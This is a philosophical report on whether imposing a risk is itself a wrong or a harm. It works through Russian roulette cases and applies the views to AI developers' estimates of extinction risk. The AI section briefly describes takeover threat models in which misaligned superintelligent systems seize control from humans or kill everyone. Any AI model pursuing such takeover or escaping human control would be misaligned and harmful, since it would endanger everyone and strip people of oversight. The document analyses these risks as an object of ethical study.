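# Risk Imposition as a Completed Wrong and Harm-Based Accounts of Wrongful AI Risk

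## Harm, wrong and risk: the question and the terms

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with risk impositions, which are acts that expose other people to a chance of harm. Drivers impose risks on pedestrians, and dam owners impose them on the towns downstream, though usually no harm follows. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the exposed people are wronged in those cases. Some think that imposing a serious enough risk wrongs them at once, whatever follows, while others think that the person who imposed the risk wrongs them only if the harm occurs. The dispute has become important in practice because some of the people who build advanced AI systems believe that those systems could kill everyone. It also matters to third parties who could reduce that risk, since it affects what they would be preventing.

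### A game of roulette

Much of the argument relies on one kind of case. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a woman, Target, asleep in her room. Her housemate, Shooter, comes in, points a revolver at her and pulls the trigger, as a round of Russian roulette. No bullet comes out, and Shooter never plays again. With one cartridge in six chambers, Shooter has put Target at a one-in-six risk of death. Suppose also that Target sleeps through it and never finds out.

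Hardly anyone doubts that Shooter did something seriously wrong. It is harder to say what, if anything, she did to Target.

The case deliberately leaves out the usual side effects. If Shooter had confessed at breakfast, Target might have become frightened, bought a lock, slept at friends' houses or moved out. These are real harms, but Bowen points out that they come later and might never occur. Without them, the case is one of pure risk, an imposed risk that never turns into the harm risked and causes no fear or disruption. Bowen traces the term to a 1986 essay by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell, discussing the work of the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, explains that the side effects must be excluded because, if imposing a risk is wrong in itself, the victim's later distress cannot be what makes it wrong. If the gun fires and kills Target,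 the risk has materialized.

### Harming, wronging and acting wrongly

On the standard counterfactual test, an event harms a person if and only if she is worse off, all things considered, than she would have been had the event not occurred. Bowen measures "worse off" by wellbeing and initially leaves open what wellbeing is. The test is morally neutral. A tree that the wind blows onto a walker harms the walker, though nobody did anything, and a woman who justifiably fights off an attacker harms the attacker.

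By this test, Target is harmed if the gun fires, because she loses the rest of her life, which is among the greatest harms a person can suffer. If the gun does not fire, her life from that night on looks identical to the life she would have had if Shooter had done nothing. So it seems that Shooter did not harm her, unless being at risk is itself bad for a person, which several philosophers believe and Bowen denies.

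To wrong someone is to breach a duty to that person. This can happen without harm. A guest who reads the host's diary and puts it back unnoticed wrongs the host, who may be no worse off for it. Harm can also happen without a wrong, as with the tree.

To act wrongly is to do what one ought not to do, all things considered, which differs from wronging someone. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan gives the example of killing an innocent person who threatens no one and has not consented. The killing might be justified if nothing else would avert some disaster, but it would still wrong the victim. It also seems possible to act wrongly without breaching a duty to any particular person, for example by poisoning, for fun, an ancient forest that nobody owns or visits.

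McMahan's case depends on the concept of a pro tanto wrong, an act that is wrong in one respect, though other considerations may justify it. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing, but breaking the promise is still pro tanto wrong, and they owe the friend an explanation.

It would be odd if every risk imposition were wrong, even in this weaker sense, because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of making toast, which exposes another person to a chance of dying in a fire on the order of one in billions. Nobody has a right that others not make toast. The obvious fix is to limit the right to high risks, such as the risk in Russian roulette. It is hard to say where the line falls, and the question matters for AI because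 the disputed probabilities range from about as low as the toast risk to higher than the risk in Russian roulette.

On the completed-wrong view, Shooter wronged Target on pulling the trigger, and nothing that happened afterwards could change that. The risk-as-harm view is a version of this on which Shooter wronged her because being put at risk made her worse off. On the harm-based view, Shooter showed a grave fault but wronged no one, because the harm never occurred. Whether a risk of harm is a wrong is therefore a separate question from whether it is a harm. Placani insists on this distinction in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, while answering yes to both questions for at least some risks.

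Whether risk is itself a harm matters beyond Shooter's case because, as Bowen points out, moral and legal theory relies on harm in several places. John Stuart Mill thought that society may restrict a person's liberty only where the conduct would harm others. Many theories of rights tie the strength of a right to how badly off its holder would be if others ignored it, which is why a right against torture is so much stronger than a right against a slap. Most theories of defensive force permit only as much force as is proportionate to the harm it averts. Suppose a third housemate sees Shooter raise the revolver and can stop her only by breaking her arm. If the chamber is empty and risk is not itself a harm, breaking her arm averts no harm. Most people would still let the housemate do it, so some other consideration has to explain why.

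### Whose one in six?

The figure of one in six depends on what information goes into it. Suppose that the cartridge in Shooter's revolver is a dud that could not have fired from any chamber. Suppose that anyone who inspected the gun, and the box of new ammunition beside it, would conclude that it held one good round. And suppose that Shooter, who was drunk while loading, believes that she put in two. Then the three standard measures of risk all differ:

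| Sense of risk | The chance of harm given | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | the facts | 0 |
| Evidence-relative | the available evidence | 1 in 6 |
| Belief-relative | what the agent believes | 1 in 3 |

Belief-relative risk bears most directly on blame, as when Shooter believed she was taking a one-in-three risk of killing her housemate. Evidence-relative risk is the more natural guide to what a person ought to do, because people can't act on facts that nobody is in a position to know.

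Objective risk is a problem for the whole topic because it implies that many pure risks are no risk at all. Even if the round was live, it was already in a chamber other than the one under the hammer when Shooter pulled the trigger, so given all the facts, the chance of a shot was zero. One can avoid this result by describing the facts more coarsely (six chambers, one round, one spin), but then one has to defend that choice of description. Anyone who thinks that Shooter wronged Target probably has evidence-relative or belief-relative risk in mind.

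### The AI case

The catastrophe that people in the field fear is losing control of AI systems more capable than any human. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the fear as one of rogue versions of superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds human ability) destroying humanity. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, defines a broader danger, "AI takeover". In the Toronto lectures reported in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he described AI systems pursuing goals and running affairs on Earth as humans do today, with an ordinary person as unable to stop them as to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after. Even if they did not, humanity would have lost the power to decide its own future.

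If there is such a risk, the agents imposing it are mainly the companies that train the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the people who direct and staff them. Everyone is exposed to the risk, including these developers, and hardly anyone else has consented to it.

The question of the risk's size reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused both companies in public posts of "gambling with our lives". Coxon claimed, without giving a probability, that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff voice more fear in private than in the press. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.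 Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reprints Hubinger's reply to Coxon, which put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The estimate is about future systems, and Hubinger considers the present risk low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026).

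Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, told the BBC the next day that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (quoted in Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). He also said that experts are guessing at the odds (Wood, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, 2026).

In November, Christiano went further, warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (quoted in Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Pressed on what "high" meant, Christiano called it something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells. On a podcast a week later, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano, who has sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit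 since September, stressed that these were a private citizen's views. On joining, Christiano had written that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (quoted in Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, while Christiano's are for a takeover within one or three years, which some or most people might survive. Because the figures measure different things, averaging them would be a mistake. Still, each can be compared with Target's risk of one in six, or about 17%. Hubinger's minimum is a little over half of that, and Christiano's 50% is three times as high, equivalent to loading three of the revolver's six chambers.

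The science writer Philip Ball doubts that the probability estimates deserve the attention they get, though he objects more to the framing of the debate than to the probabilities. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists have assumed the people who make the technology must know best, with remarkably little inquiry into where their claims come from. Ball seems right to warn against this deference, since an engineer who can train a model has no special record of forecasting the end of the world. His argument supports giving the estimates less weight, but it doesn't supply a lower estimate. The suspicion that the alarm is a form of marketing also fits poorly with the case of Coxon, who gave up the job.

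In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained more bluntly that Hinton's number rests on no science or research. Nvidia sells the chips that much of this AI runs on, but that does not make the complaint false, and Hinton more or less accepts it. In an October interview with the *Guardian*, Hinton gave a range of 10% to 20% for extinction within the next few decades, then denied that this was a prediction. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, he gave the number to convey that the danger is real and serious, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

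The risk that Hubinger, Hinton and Christiano have reported is belief-relative. Their reports are some evidence about the evidence-relative risk, and nobody knows the objective risk. Ignorance of the odds is a poor excuse for imposing a risk. Few people would think better of Shooter if she had picked up a revolver without checking how many chambers were loaded. Ignorance would be a good excuse only if the available evidence showed that the danger was nearly as low as in the toast example, which the sceptics would need to show. A passenger can decline to get into Hinton's car, but most of the people whom AI developers may be putting at risk have no such choice, like Target.

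### What a bystander would be preventing

In this report, a bystander is a third party who could reduce a risk but does not impose it or help to impose it. The housemate in the corridor is one example. For AI, a bystander might be a charitable donor, a legislator or a researcher with no ties to the developers.

Bystanders can intervene at different points. The housemate might grab Shooter's wrist before she pulls the trigger or, if it is too late for that, shove Target's bed out of the line of fire. Similarly, a donor might fund a campaign to stop a company from training a dangerous system, or defences that would keep people alive if such a system escaped control. Each of these interventions makes a death less likely. Whether each also prevents a wrong, and which one, depends on whether the wrong occurs when the risk is imposed or only when the harm occurs.

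The other question is about priority. Some risks are natural, meaning that no agent imposes them. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes are the usual examples. Suppose a donor can lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand by funding work on either AI or asteroids, at the same cost. With about eight billion people alive, each option saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If only harm matters, the donor has no reason to prefer either option. But the AI project might also stop some people from wronging others, which the asteroid project would not do. Does that give the donor a further reason to choose the AI project, and if so, how strong a reason?

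## The view that imposing a risk is already a wrong

Once Shooter has pulled the trigger, she has done everything she is going to do to Target, and luck decides whether Target is harmed. If she owed Target a duty, it was presumably one she could keep or break by her own conduct, since she could hardly have a duty to be lucky. So she had a duty not to pull the trigger, and she broke it whether or not there was a round in the chamber. This is the main thought behind the completed-wrong view. Parr and Slavny (2019) write in *What's Wrong with Risk?* that people who impose risks do wrong "when they cast the dice, not just when they turn up snake eyes".

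That argument concerns when Shooter acted wrongly, and a further argument is needed to show that she wronged Target. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith identifies three signs that a player of Russian roulette infringes a right of the victim's. No amount of pleasure, the player's or anyone else's, could justify the act. The victim or a passer-by could use force, even extreme force, to prevent it. And unless the player had a strong reason or excuse, the state could punish her, perhaps severely. Smith treats these signs as evidence that could be overturned. Punishment is probably the weakest of them, because a court might punish Shooter for her fault alone, and a harm-based theorist also accepts that she was at fault. The permission to use force is stronger evidence, because people may not usually break a housemate's arm just to stop her from behaving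 badly, but they may do it to defend someone whose rights she is about to infringe.

The person at risk also seems to have a complaint. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, points out that carelessness could be wrong only if imposing a risk is the kind of act that needs justifying. According to Anthony Sebok's Jotwell review of the article, Oberdiek thinks that if a drunk driver narrowly misses a woman, she could truthfully tell him that he wronged her, even if she was neither hurt nor upset.

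Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, start from real complaints. In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks and waved guns at the self-driving cars that Google was testing there, and slashed their tyres. A car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of one couple, the O'Polkas, and his mother said, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." The residents knew about the cars and feared them, so this was not a pure risk in the strict sense, and some of their anger was no doubt about the fear. But the mother's complaint was that nobody had asked, and she could have made it even if she had been calm.

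Philosophers who accept the completed-wrong view disagree about what Shooter did to Target that wronged her at once. In *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, Maheshwari (2024) sorts their answers into two groups. On "Isolationist" accounts, called independent here, risking does something objectionable to people that is distinct from the harm it could lead to. On "Unificationist" accounts, called derived here, risking a harm is wrong because causing that harm would be wrong. The independent accounts include the risk-as-harm view and several others that do not depend on any loss of wellbeing.

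### Accounts on which risking is a separate wrong

Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if the walker never learns of it and happens to go another way. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Oberdiek holds that an autonomous life requires a variety of options, so taking safe options away from a person limits her autonomy. He calls this loss a "nonmaterial harm", meaning it need not affect her body, property or peace of mind.

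A person can lose options without noticing. Kenneth Simons, reviewing Oberdiek's later book for Jotwell, recalls John Locke's example of a man who willingly stays in a room because he is enjoying the conversation, unaware that someone has locked the door and he is not free to leave.

Simons still doubts that the loss of options is the main problem with imposing a risk. Suppose a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. The surgeon has not made any of the patient's choices more dangerous than the others. Oberdiek could answer that the sponge makes all of them unsafe, but then the problem is simply that the sponge might kill the patient. The risk of extinction from AI is more like the sponge than the trap. Staying at home or moving to the country would not make anyone safer from a rogue superintelligence,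 so if developers wrong people by exposing them to that risk, they don't do it mainly by reducing people's safe options.

Sebok raises a different doubt in his Jotwell review. After the risk has passed, the victim has the same options as before, so it is unclear in what sense anyone altered her autonomy. Locke's example suggests a partial reply. If someone unlocks the door before the man gets up, he was still locked in for an hour. But Target lost the option of lying safely in bed for only a fraction of a second, while she was asleep. If that was all Shooter did to her, it is hard to see why it was so serious.

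Arguably she did not lose even that, because the chamber was empty. Parr and Slavny call this the Determinism Objection. If earlier events fix everything later, a harm that never occurred was never going to occur, so the "risk" of it closed off nothing. They raise the same objection to the risk-as-harm view.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry bases the right against risk on an interest instead of on options. According to Maheshwari, Perry thinks that besides their interest in staying alive and unhurt, people have a second-order interest in not being subject to risk. This fits the sponge case better, since the patient has that interest however many options remain open. But the second-order interest may not be separate from the first. If not being at risk matters to Target only because dying would be so bad for her, then her right against risk rests on her interest in staying alive, and the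 account is a derived one after all. Maheshwari also cites Perry among the writers who hint that the wrong of risking is "derived recursively" from the wrong of harming.

Maheshwari and Nyholm locate the wrong in the relationship between the parties. They rely on the republican idea of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop. On this idea, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at will and without penalty. Pettit calls such power arbitrary, and being subject to it is domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that many risk impositions are dominating because they put one person's safety at another's mercy. They note that the companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and that no law required anyone to consult the residents.

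The Domination Account applies to pure risk without difficulty, because the wrong depends on the power and not on the outcome. Unlike the other independent accounts, it also implies that imposing the same chance of an accident could be wrong in one town and acceptable in another where people had a real say in whether the tests went ahead. A developer could therefore reduce this wrong by giving the exposed people some control over the danger, even if the danger stayed the same.

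The domination account fits Russian roulette less well. A housemate who owns a revolver, and whom nobody could stop, has power over Target every night, even on nights when the revolver stays in its drawer. Domination would explain what is wrong with living like that, but not obviously why pulling the trigger was so much worse. In reply to a similar objection, Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk can itself deepen the domination or extend it into a new part of someone's life. In their example, employers who already controlled office cleaners' pay in March 2020 then also controlled whether the cleaners caught the coronavirus, by not telling them that infected people had used the rooms.

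Maheshwari and Nyholm also consider someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour's dog. The republican ideal is about relations between adults, so it is not obvious that anyone can dominate a dog. They accept that different risk impositions can be wrong for different reasons. But it would be strange if roulette on the dog and roulette on its owner were wrong for unrelated reasons. It is more natural to think that both are wrong because the gun could have gone off.

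### Accounts that start from the wrong of harming

Derived accounts begin with that thought. If someone asks why Shooter should not have done it, the ordinary answer is that she could have killed Target, and few people would mention options or domination. Maheshwari takes this answer as one piece of evidence for derived accounts. She adds that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something if doing it would be wrong, but not if doing it would be permissible, as when a rescuer has to injure people to save their lives. She grants that there are exceptions. Killing a pedestrian is wrong, but driving to work is usually permissible even though it risks killing one.

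Maheshwari's most important argument is about degrees of wrongness. Suppose that Shooter's revolver had held a paint pellet in one of its six chambers. She would have imposed a one-in-six risk of a ruined nightshirt, which would have been nasty but far less wrong than what she did. When the probability is the same, imposing a risk is worse if the harm risked is worse. Maheshwari finds it hard to think of a case where an act becomes more wrong but risking it stays equally wrong. The obvious explanation is that the reasons against risking an act come from the reasons against doing it.

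A defender of an independent account can accommodate some of this. Death closes off more options than paint does, and on the risk-as-harm view a risk of death is a greater harm than a risk of a stain. Maheshwari concedes this but responds by changing the case so that the gun is a fake, though the person holding it does not know. The victim now loses no options, none of her interests suffers, and the gun gives the player no real power over her. Yet he still acts wrongly, and the wrong is worse if he believes that the gun fires bullets than if he believes that it fires paint. Only what he took himself to be risking can explain the difference. That seems right, and it counts against every independent account as a complete explanation. Maheshwari does not reject these accounts, though. She thinks that the two families are compatible, and that a full list of what is wrong with an act of risking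 would often include items from both.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, had already built a derived account in terms of rights. He argues that any plausible theory of rights includes something like a right that others not harm us, and that it would be surprising if this right had little to do with the morality of risking harm. His Risk Thesis proposes that people also have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. The burden a risk places on someone depends on the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm, or as one unit for certain. The right itself thus connects the wrong of imposing a risk to the harm risked.

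Parr and Slavny explain the wrong of imposing a risk without appealing to a special right. On their Buck-Passing Account, when it is wrong to risk doing something, that is because the agent raises the probability of the facts that would make doing it wrong. If killing Target would be wrong because it would violate her right to life, then Shooter's act was wrong because it made that violation more likely. The same reasoning applies if killing her would be wrong because of the years she would lose, since Shooter's act made that loss more likely. The account can therefore be combined with different theories of why killing is wrong.

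Maheshwari has two objections. She argues that some of the facts that make an act wrong do not become more probable when someone imposes a risk. Suppose a murder is wrong partly because the murderer intends to kill. A man who plays Russian roulette with that intention already has it, so playing doesn't raise the probability that he will have it. The intention counts directly against his act. (She allows one odd exception, in which a man tosses a coin and resolves to form the intention if it lands heads.) The argument also applies to moral theories on which an act is wrong because it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Such a principle may forbid the roulette itself, not merely something the roulette makes more likely.

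She also argues that the account explains too little. To risk killing someone is to raise the probability of killing them, so the account is close to the claim that imposing a risk is wrong because it imposes a risk.

The objection about intentions is sound, but Parr and Slavny could answer it with a small change, by counting facts that already hold as well as those the act makes more likely. The charge of circularity seems less fair. "It raised the chance of her losing forty years of life" does explain something, because it specifies what became more likely. Parr and Slavny admit that their account rests on a basic claim about what matters morally that is hard to argue for independently, but the same is true of most moral theories.

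Maheshwari's replacement is the Simple Account: when it is wrong to risk doing something, it is wrong because of the general moral fact that doing it is wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson described an obstacle to this view. If no bullet fires, Shooter does not harm Target, so no fact of her harming Target can explain why she acted wrongly. Maheshwari answers that Thomson was looking for a particular fact, the wrongness of this killing, which does not exist because no killing took place. The general fact that killing is wrong does not depend on whether Shooter kills anyone. Maheshwari compares risking to attempting. A failed attempt at murder is wrong because murder is wrong, even though no murder took place.

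The Simple Account does not fully defend the completed-wrong view. It explains why Shooter acted wrongly, but a harm-based theorist could accept that explanation and still deny that she wronged anyone. To show that she wronged Target, one has to add that the duty not to risk killing Target is owed to Target, just as the duty not to kill her is. This is a natural addition, and McCarthy's right includes it, since a right always belongs to somebody. The Simple Account also covers only risks that are already wrong to impose, so it cannot distinguish Shooter from someone making toast, who also risks killing a neighbour.

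### The paralysis problem

The toast example raises the main difficulty for the completed-wrong view. Many moral theories include a constraint against harming people, even for the sake of a greater good. In 1991 the American philosopher Shelly Kagan observed that such a constraint cannot apply only to acts that actually cause harm: "some forms of merely risking harm to another must be prohibited as well" (quoted in Maheshwari). But if the constraint extends to risk as such, it forbids driving, cooking and most other activities. Maheshwari distinguishes Kagan's problem from a version about individual rights. If everyone has a right against exposure to any risk, then everyone constantly infringes everyone else's rights.

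She counts the problem in favour of derived accounts, because it would never arise if the wrong of risking had nothing to do with the wrong of harming. She is right, but this also means that derived accounts face the problem directly. Independent accounts face milder forms of it. Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest does not affect the autonomy of someone who lives and works in a city, so not every risk limits people's options in a way that matters. Maheshwari and Nyholm consider a frisbee player who puts others in the park at slight risk without asking them. They argue that even if this involves some domination, it is only pro tanto wrong, and the benefits of letting people play in parks outweigh it.

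McCarthy gives the same kind of reply in more detail. Rights are not absolute, so the Risk Thesis does not forbid nearly everything. If you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a little of a drug you own to save my life, I may take it, but I still infringe your right, which is why I owe you compensation afterwards. McCarthy suggests that a person may infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden to its holder. The greater the burden, the more good it takes, and some burdens may be so great that no amount of good would be enough. Everyday risks are tiny burdens, so the pleasure of a drive in the country can justify them. Speeding needs a reason such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is impermissible in normal circumstances, whatever the benefits.

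For a small chance of killing everyone, this reply gives different results depending on how one adds up the burdens. If the chance is one in a million, each person bears the same burden as Jones, who in one of McCarthy's examples lives by a road where someone drives for pleasure on Sunday mornings. Considered one person at a time, the extinction risk would need no more justification than the drive. But it infringes the rights of eight billion people instead of one, and the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which only a very great good could outweigh. At Hubinger's figure of 10% or more, it makes little difference how one adds, because a one-in-ten chance of death is a very heavy burden even for one person. Compensation doesn't help either, because the drug owner can send me a bill, but nobody would be left after an extinction to pay or be paid.

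Smith has two complaints about McCarthy's reply. The first is that a right that a wish for toast can outweigh is hardly worth having. The second is that the reply has trouble with low-risk roulette. In this case, there are a hundred thousand six-chamber revolvers, and only one of them holds a bullet. Someone picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The chance of a death is one in 600,000, and adding more empty revolvers can make it even smaller than the risk from making toast. Pulling the trigger would still be outrageous, although making toast is fine.

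McCarthy thinks the difference lies in intention, because a roulette player means to impose a risk while a driver only foresees one. Smith responds by imagining a man with a broken toaster who is offered a slice of toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, not to endanger anyone, but if he accepts, he is hardly any better than someone who plays for the thrill. Conversely, a man who switches on his toaster purely to impose a tiny risk on his neighbour is unpleasant, but nobody may break his fingers to stop him. If Smith is right, AI developers could not excuse themselves by pointing out that they don't intend any catastrophe, since the man who accepts the toast doesn't intend any harm either.

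The other common reply limits the right to risks above a threshold. This allows people to make toast without implying that rights are easily overridden, but it also permits low-risk roulette. If the threshold were one in 500,000, for example, the game with a hundred thousand revolvers would infringe no right.

Thresholds also give odd results for risks spread over many people. In an example Smith takes from McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning each of a million people downstream. If the individual risks are independent, the chance that dumping in the river poisons somebody is nearly two in three. But if the threshold is between the two individual risks, only dumping in the pond infringes a right, so the river looks like the better choice.

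Extinction is an unusual case of a spread risk because either everybody dies or nobody does. Each person's risk is therefore the same as the risk that somebody is harmed, unlike in the river case, where a low risk to each person produces a high risk that somebody is harmed. The difficulty still arises with the number of expected deaths, because a chance of extinction just under one in 500,000 would infringe nobody's right but amounts to almost 16,000 deaths in expectation. A threshold also gives people a reason to divide a risk into portions. If a thousand training runs each carried an extinction risk of one in 600,000, none would exceed the threshold, but together they would expose everyone to a risk of roughly one in 600.

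Hubinger and Hinton have both put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. That is at least 50,000 times a threshold of one in 500,000, and at least a hundred times a threshold of one in a thousand. If the right threshold is between those two, its exact position would matter only if the true risk were at least a hundred times lower than they think.

### Probable outcomes and abnormal ones

Smith keeps the threshold but changes what it measures. If the sleeping person dies in low-risk roulette, nobody will ask how it could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and this one was as normal a place as any other. Similarly, every sequence of winning lottery numbers is improbable, but none calls for a special explanation. But if a neighbour dies because someone made toast, people will want to know what went wrong, such as whether the wiring was faulty, or why nobody put the fire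 out or raised the alarm.

Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs special explanation by factors beyond the act itself. He makes this precise by ranking possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone, by how normal they are. The most normal worlds have rank zero, the next most normal have rank one, and so on. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act leads to the harm, minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which someone performs the act. This is zero for Russian roulette, however many revolvers there are, and high for making toast. The less abnormal a harm would be, the greater its "normic risk". Smith proposes that people have a right against high normic risk, which low-risk roulette infringes and making toast does not.

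The proposal also deals with risks spread across many people. If somebody downstream falls ill in a fairly normal world, then some particular person falls ill in that world, and that person is at high normic risk. So a group can't be at high normic risk while each of its members is at low risk. If people downstream use the river in the ordinary way, and drinking a harmful amount would need no special explanation, dumping the chemical infringes a million rights.

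Smith admits that different details can reverse this conclusion. Suppose that a high fence and the threat of prosecution keep people away from the river. Anyone who fell ill would have had to trespass, which would call for explanation, so dumping the chemical might not infringe anyone's right. This could be true even if so many people lived downstream that somebody would probably climb the fence and be poisoned. Smith accepts this result and suggests that it holds because the person who took the risk is not fully responsible for harm that occurs only when independent factors interfere.

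For AI, the question is then whether a catastrophe would need a special explanation. Suppose that a company trained a system far more capable than any human, without a method for making it pursue the goals its developers intended. (By Hubinger's account, Anthropic has no plan for this yet.) If the system had other goals and killed everyone, that would probably need no special explanation, because the system had to have some goals and nothing ensured that they were safe. This case is like the bullet in the chamber, and on Smith's view the company would infringe the rights of everyone alive, however low the probability of catastrophe was. But suppose that the company had a well-tested method, and that several independent safeguards would all have to fail before the system could do any damage. A catastrophe would then be more like the toaster fire, and the company might infringe no one's rights.

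Whether an act infringes rights can depend on how it is described. "Training a large model" normally causes no serious harm, but the same can't be said of "training a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align". Smith acknowledges that it can be hard to decide how much detail to include in the description. A company that wanted to avoid being accused of infringing rights would have good reason to prefer the less specific description.

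A more serious worry is that a catastrophe could be abnormal and also quite probable, like the poisonings in the fenced river. It is hard to accept that a 10% chance of extinction infringes nobody's rights just because each way of dying would need special explanation. Smith mentions, but does not develop, the option of holding both threshold views, so that people have a right against harms that are too probable and also against harms that would be too normal. For extinction risks this combination seems better than either view alone, because it makes it wrong to gamble with everyone's lives at any odds, or to impose a 10% risk no matter how many safeguards would have to fail.

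This view still permits, as far as rights go, a very small but abnormal chance of killing everyone, and it would treat such a risk to eight billion people the same as such a risk to one. Smith advises people who think the river must always be worse than the pond to stop trying to get that result from rights alone, and the same advice applies here. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is surely worse than a one-in-a-million chance of one death, and the reason has to include the number of people who would die.

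## The view that being put at risk is itself a harm

Most wrongs that people do to each other also make somebody worse off, so it is natural to look for a way that Shooter made Target's life worse. On the risk-as-harm view, Target lost something when Shooter pulled the trigger, and Shooter wronged her in the familiar way, by harming her. Someone who holds this view doesn't have to explain how Target could have a serious complaint about an act that left her no worse off.

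Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, points out that other questions also depend on whether a risk is itself a harm. Many people think that wrongdoers owe compensation only to those they have harmed, in which case Shooter owes Target nothing unless the risk harmed her. Some moral theories hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Anyone who accepts such a theory and condemns Shooter's act has to say whom it was bad for, and Target is the obvious candidate.

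It is hard to say what Target lost, since her life afterwards was the same as if Shooter had stayed in her own room. The loss must be one that a person can suffer without feeling it and without any later effect. Defenders of the view have proposed her autonomy, her dignity and the satisfaction of her preferences. They generally adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of a harm as a setback to a legitimate interest, which allows for losses that a person never notices.

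### The preference not to be at risk

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, bases the argument on preferences. Other things being equal, people like having a chance of a benefit and dislike having a chance of a harm. According to Rowe, Finkelstein holds that satisfying a preference benefits a person and thwarting it harms her, so an unwanted risk lowers her welfare as soon as she is exposed to it. Target would certainly have said, if asked beforehand, that she did not want Shooter to play, and it makes no difference that she was asleep when he did. On this account, the host whose guest secretly reads his diary is also worse off, because he wanted nobody to read it.

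Critics object that this argument faces a dilemma about which preferences count. Bowen gives the example of someone who wants a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has developed a severe cherry allergy. If his actual desires determine what is good for him, eating the pie is good for him, which seems absurd. Perry adds that people can want almost anything, so some may not mind being at risk.

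The alternative is to count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. But then the risk seems to disappear, because Target would know whether the gun was going to fire. If it was, she would face a certain harm rather than a risk, and if it wasn't, she would have nothing to object to.

Bowen thinks Finkelstein's argument survives both halves of the dilemma. A risk doesn't harm someone who really doesn't mind it, but that is simply what it means for wellbeing to depend on a person's own attitudes. Eating the pie may be good in one respect for someone who wants it but bad for him overall, because the allergic reaction frustrates so many of his other desires. Someone who eats the pie without wanting it and then falls ill does seem slightly worse off than someone who wanted it.

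Informed desires cause no trouble either if the person is informed about her situation but not about how things will turn out. Suppose that the allergy flares up only half the time. The man can know this before he eats and still not know whether he will be ill today. Similarly, Target could know that there was one round in six chambers and object to the game for that reason. (If earlier events fix everything later, she would have to be reasonably well informed instead of fully informed, or she could work out the result.)

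Bowen's own objection is that the desire not to be at risk is the wrong kind of desire to affect wellbeing. He borrows an example in which Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing. The snow does him no good, because he wanted it only for the sake of skiing. Bowen adds a case in which someone wants an apple that is too high to reach, so he also wants a ladder. He finds one and gets the apple. It would be silly to think his life goes better than if the apple had been within reach, just because he has satisfied two desires instead of one. So it seems that satisfying or frustrating a desire affects wellbeing only if the person wants the thing for its own sake.

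Target presumably wanted not to be at risk because she wanted not to be shot. She was not shot, so on this theory she lost nothing.

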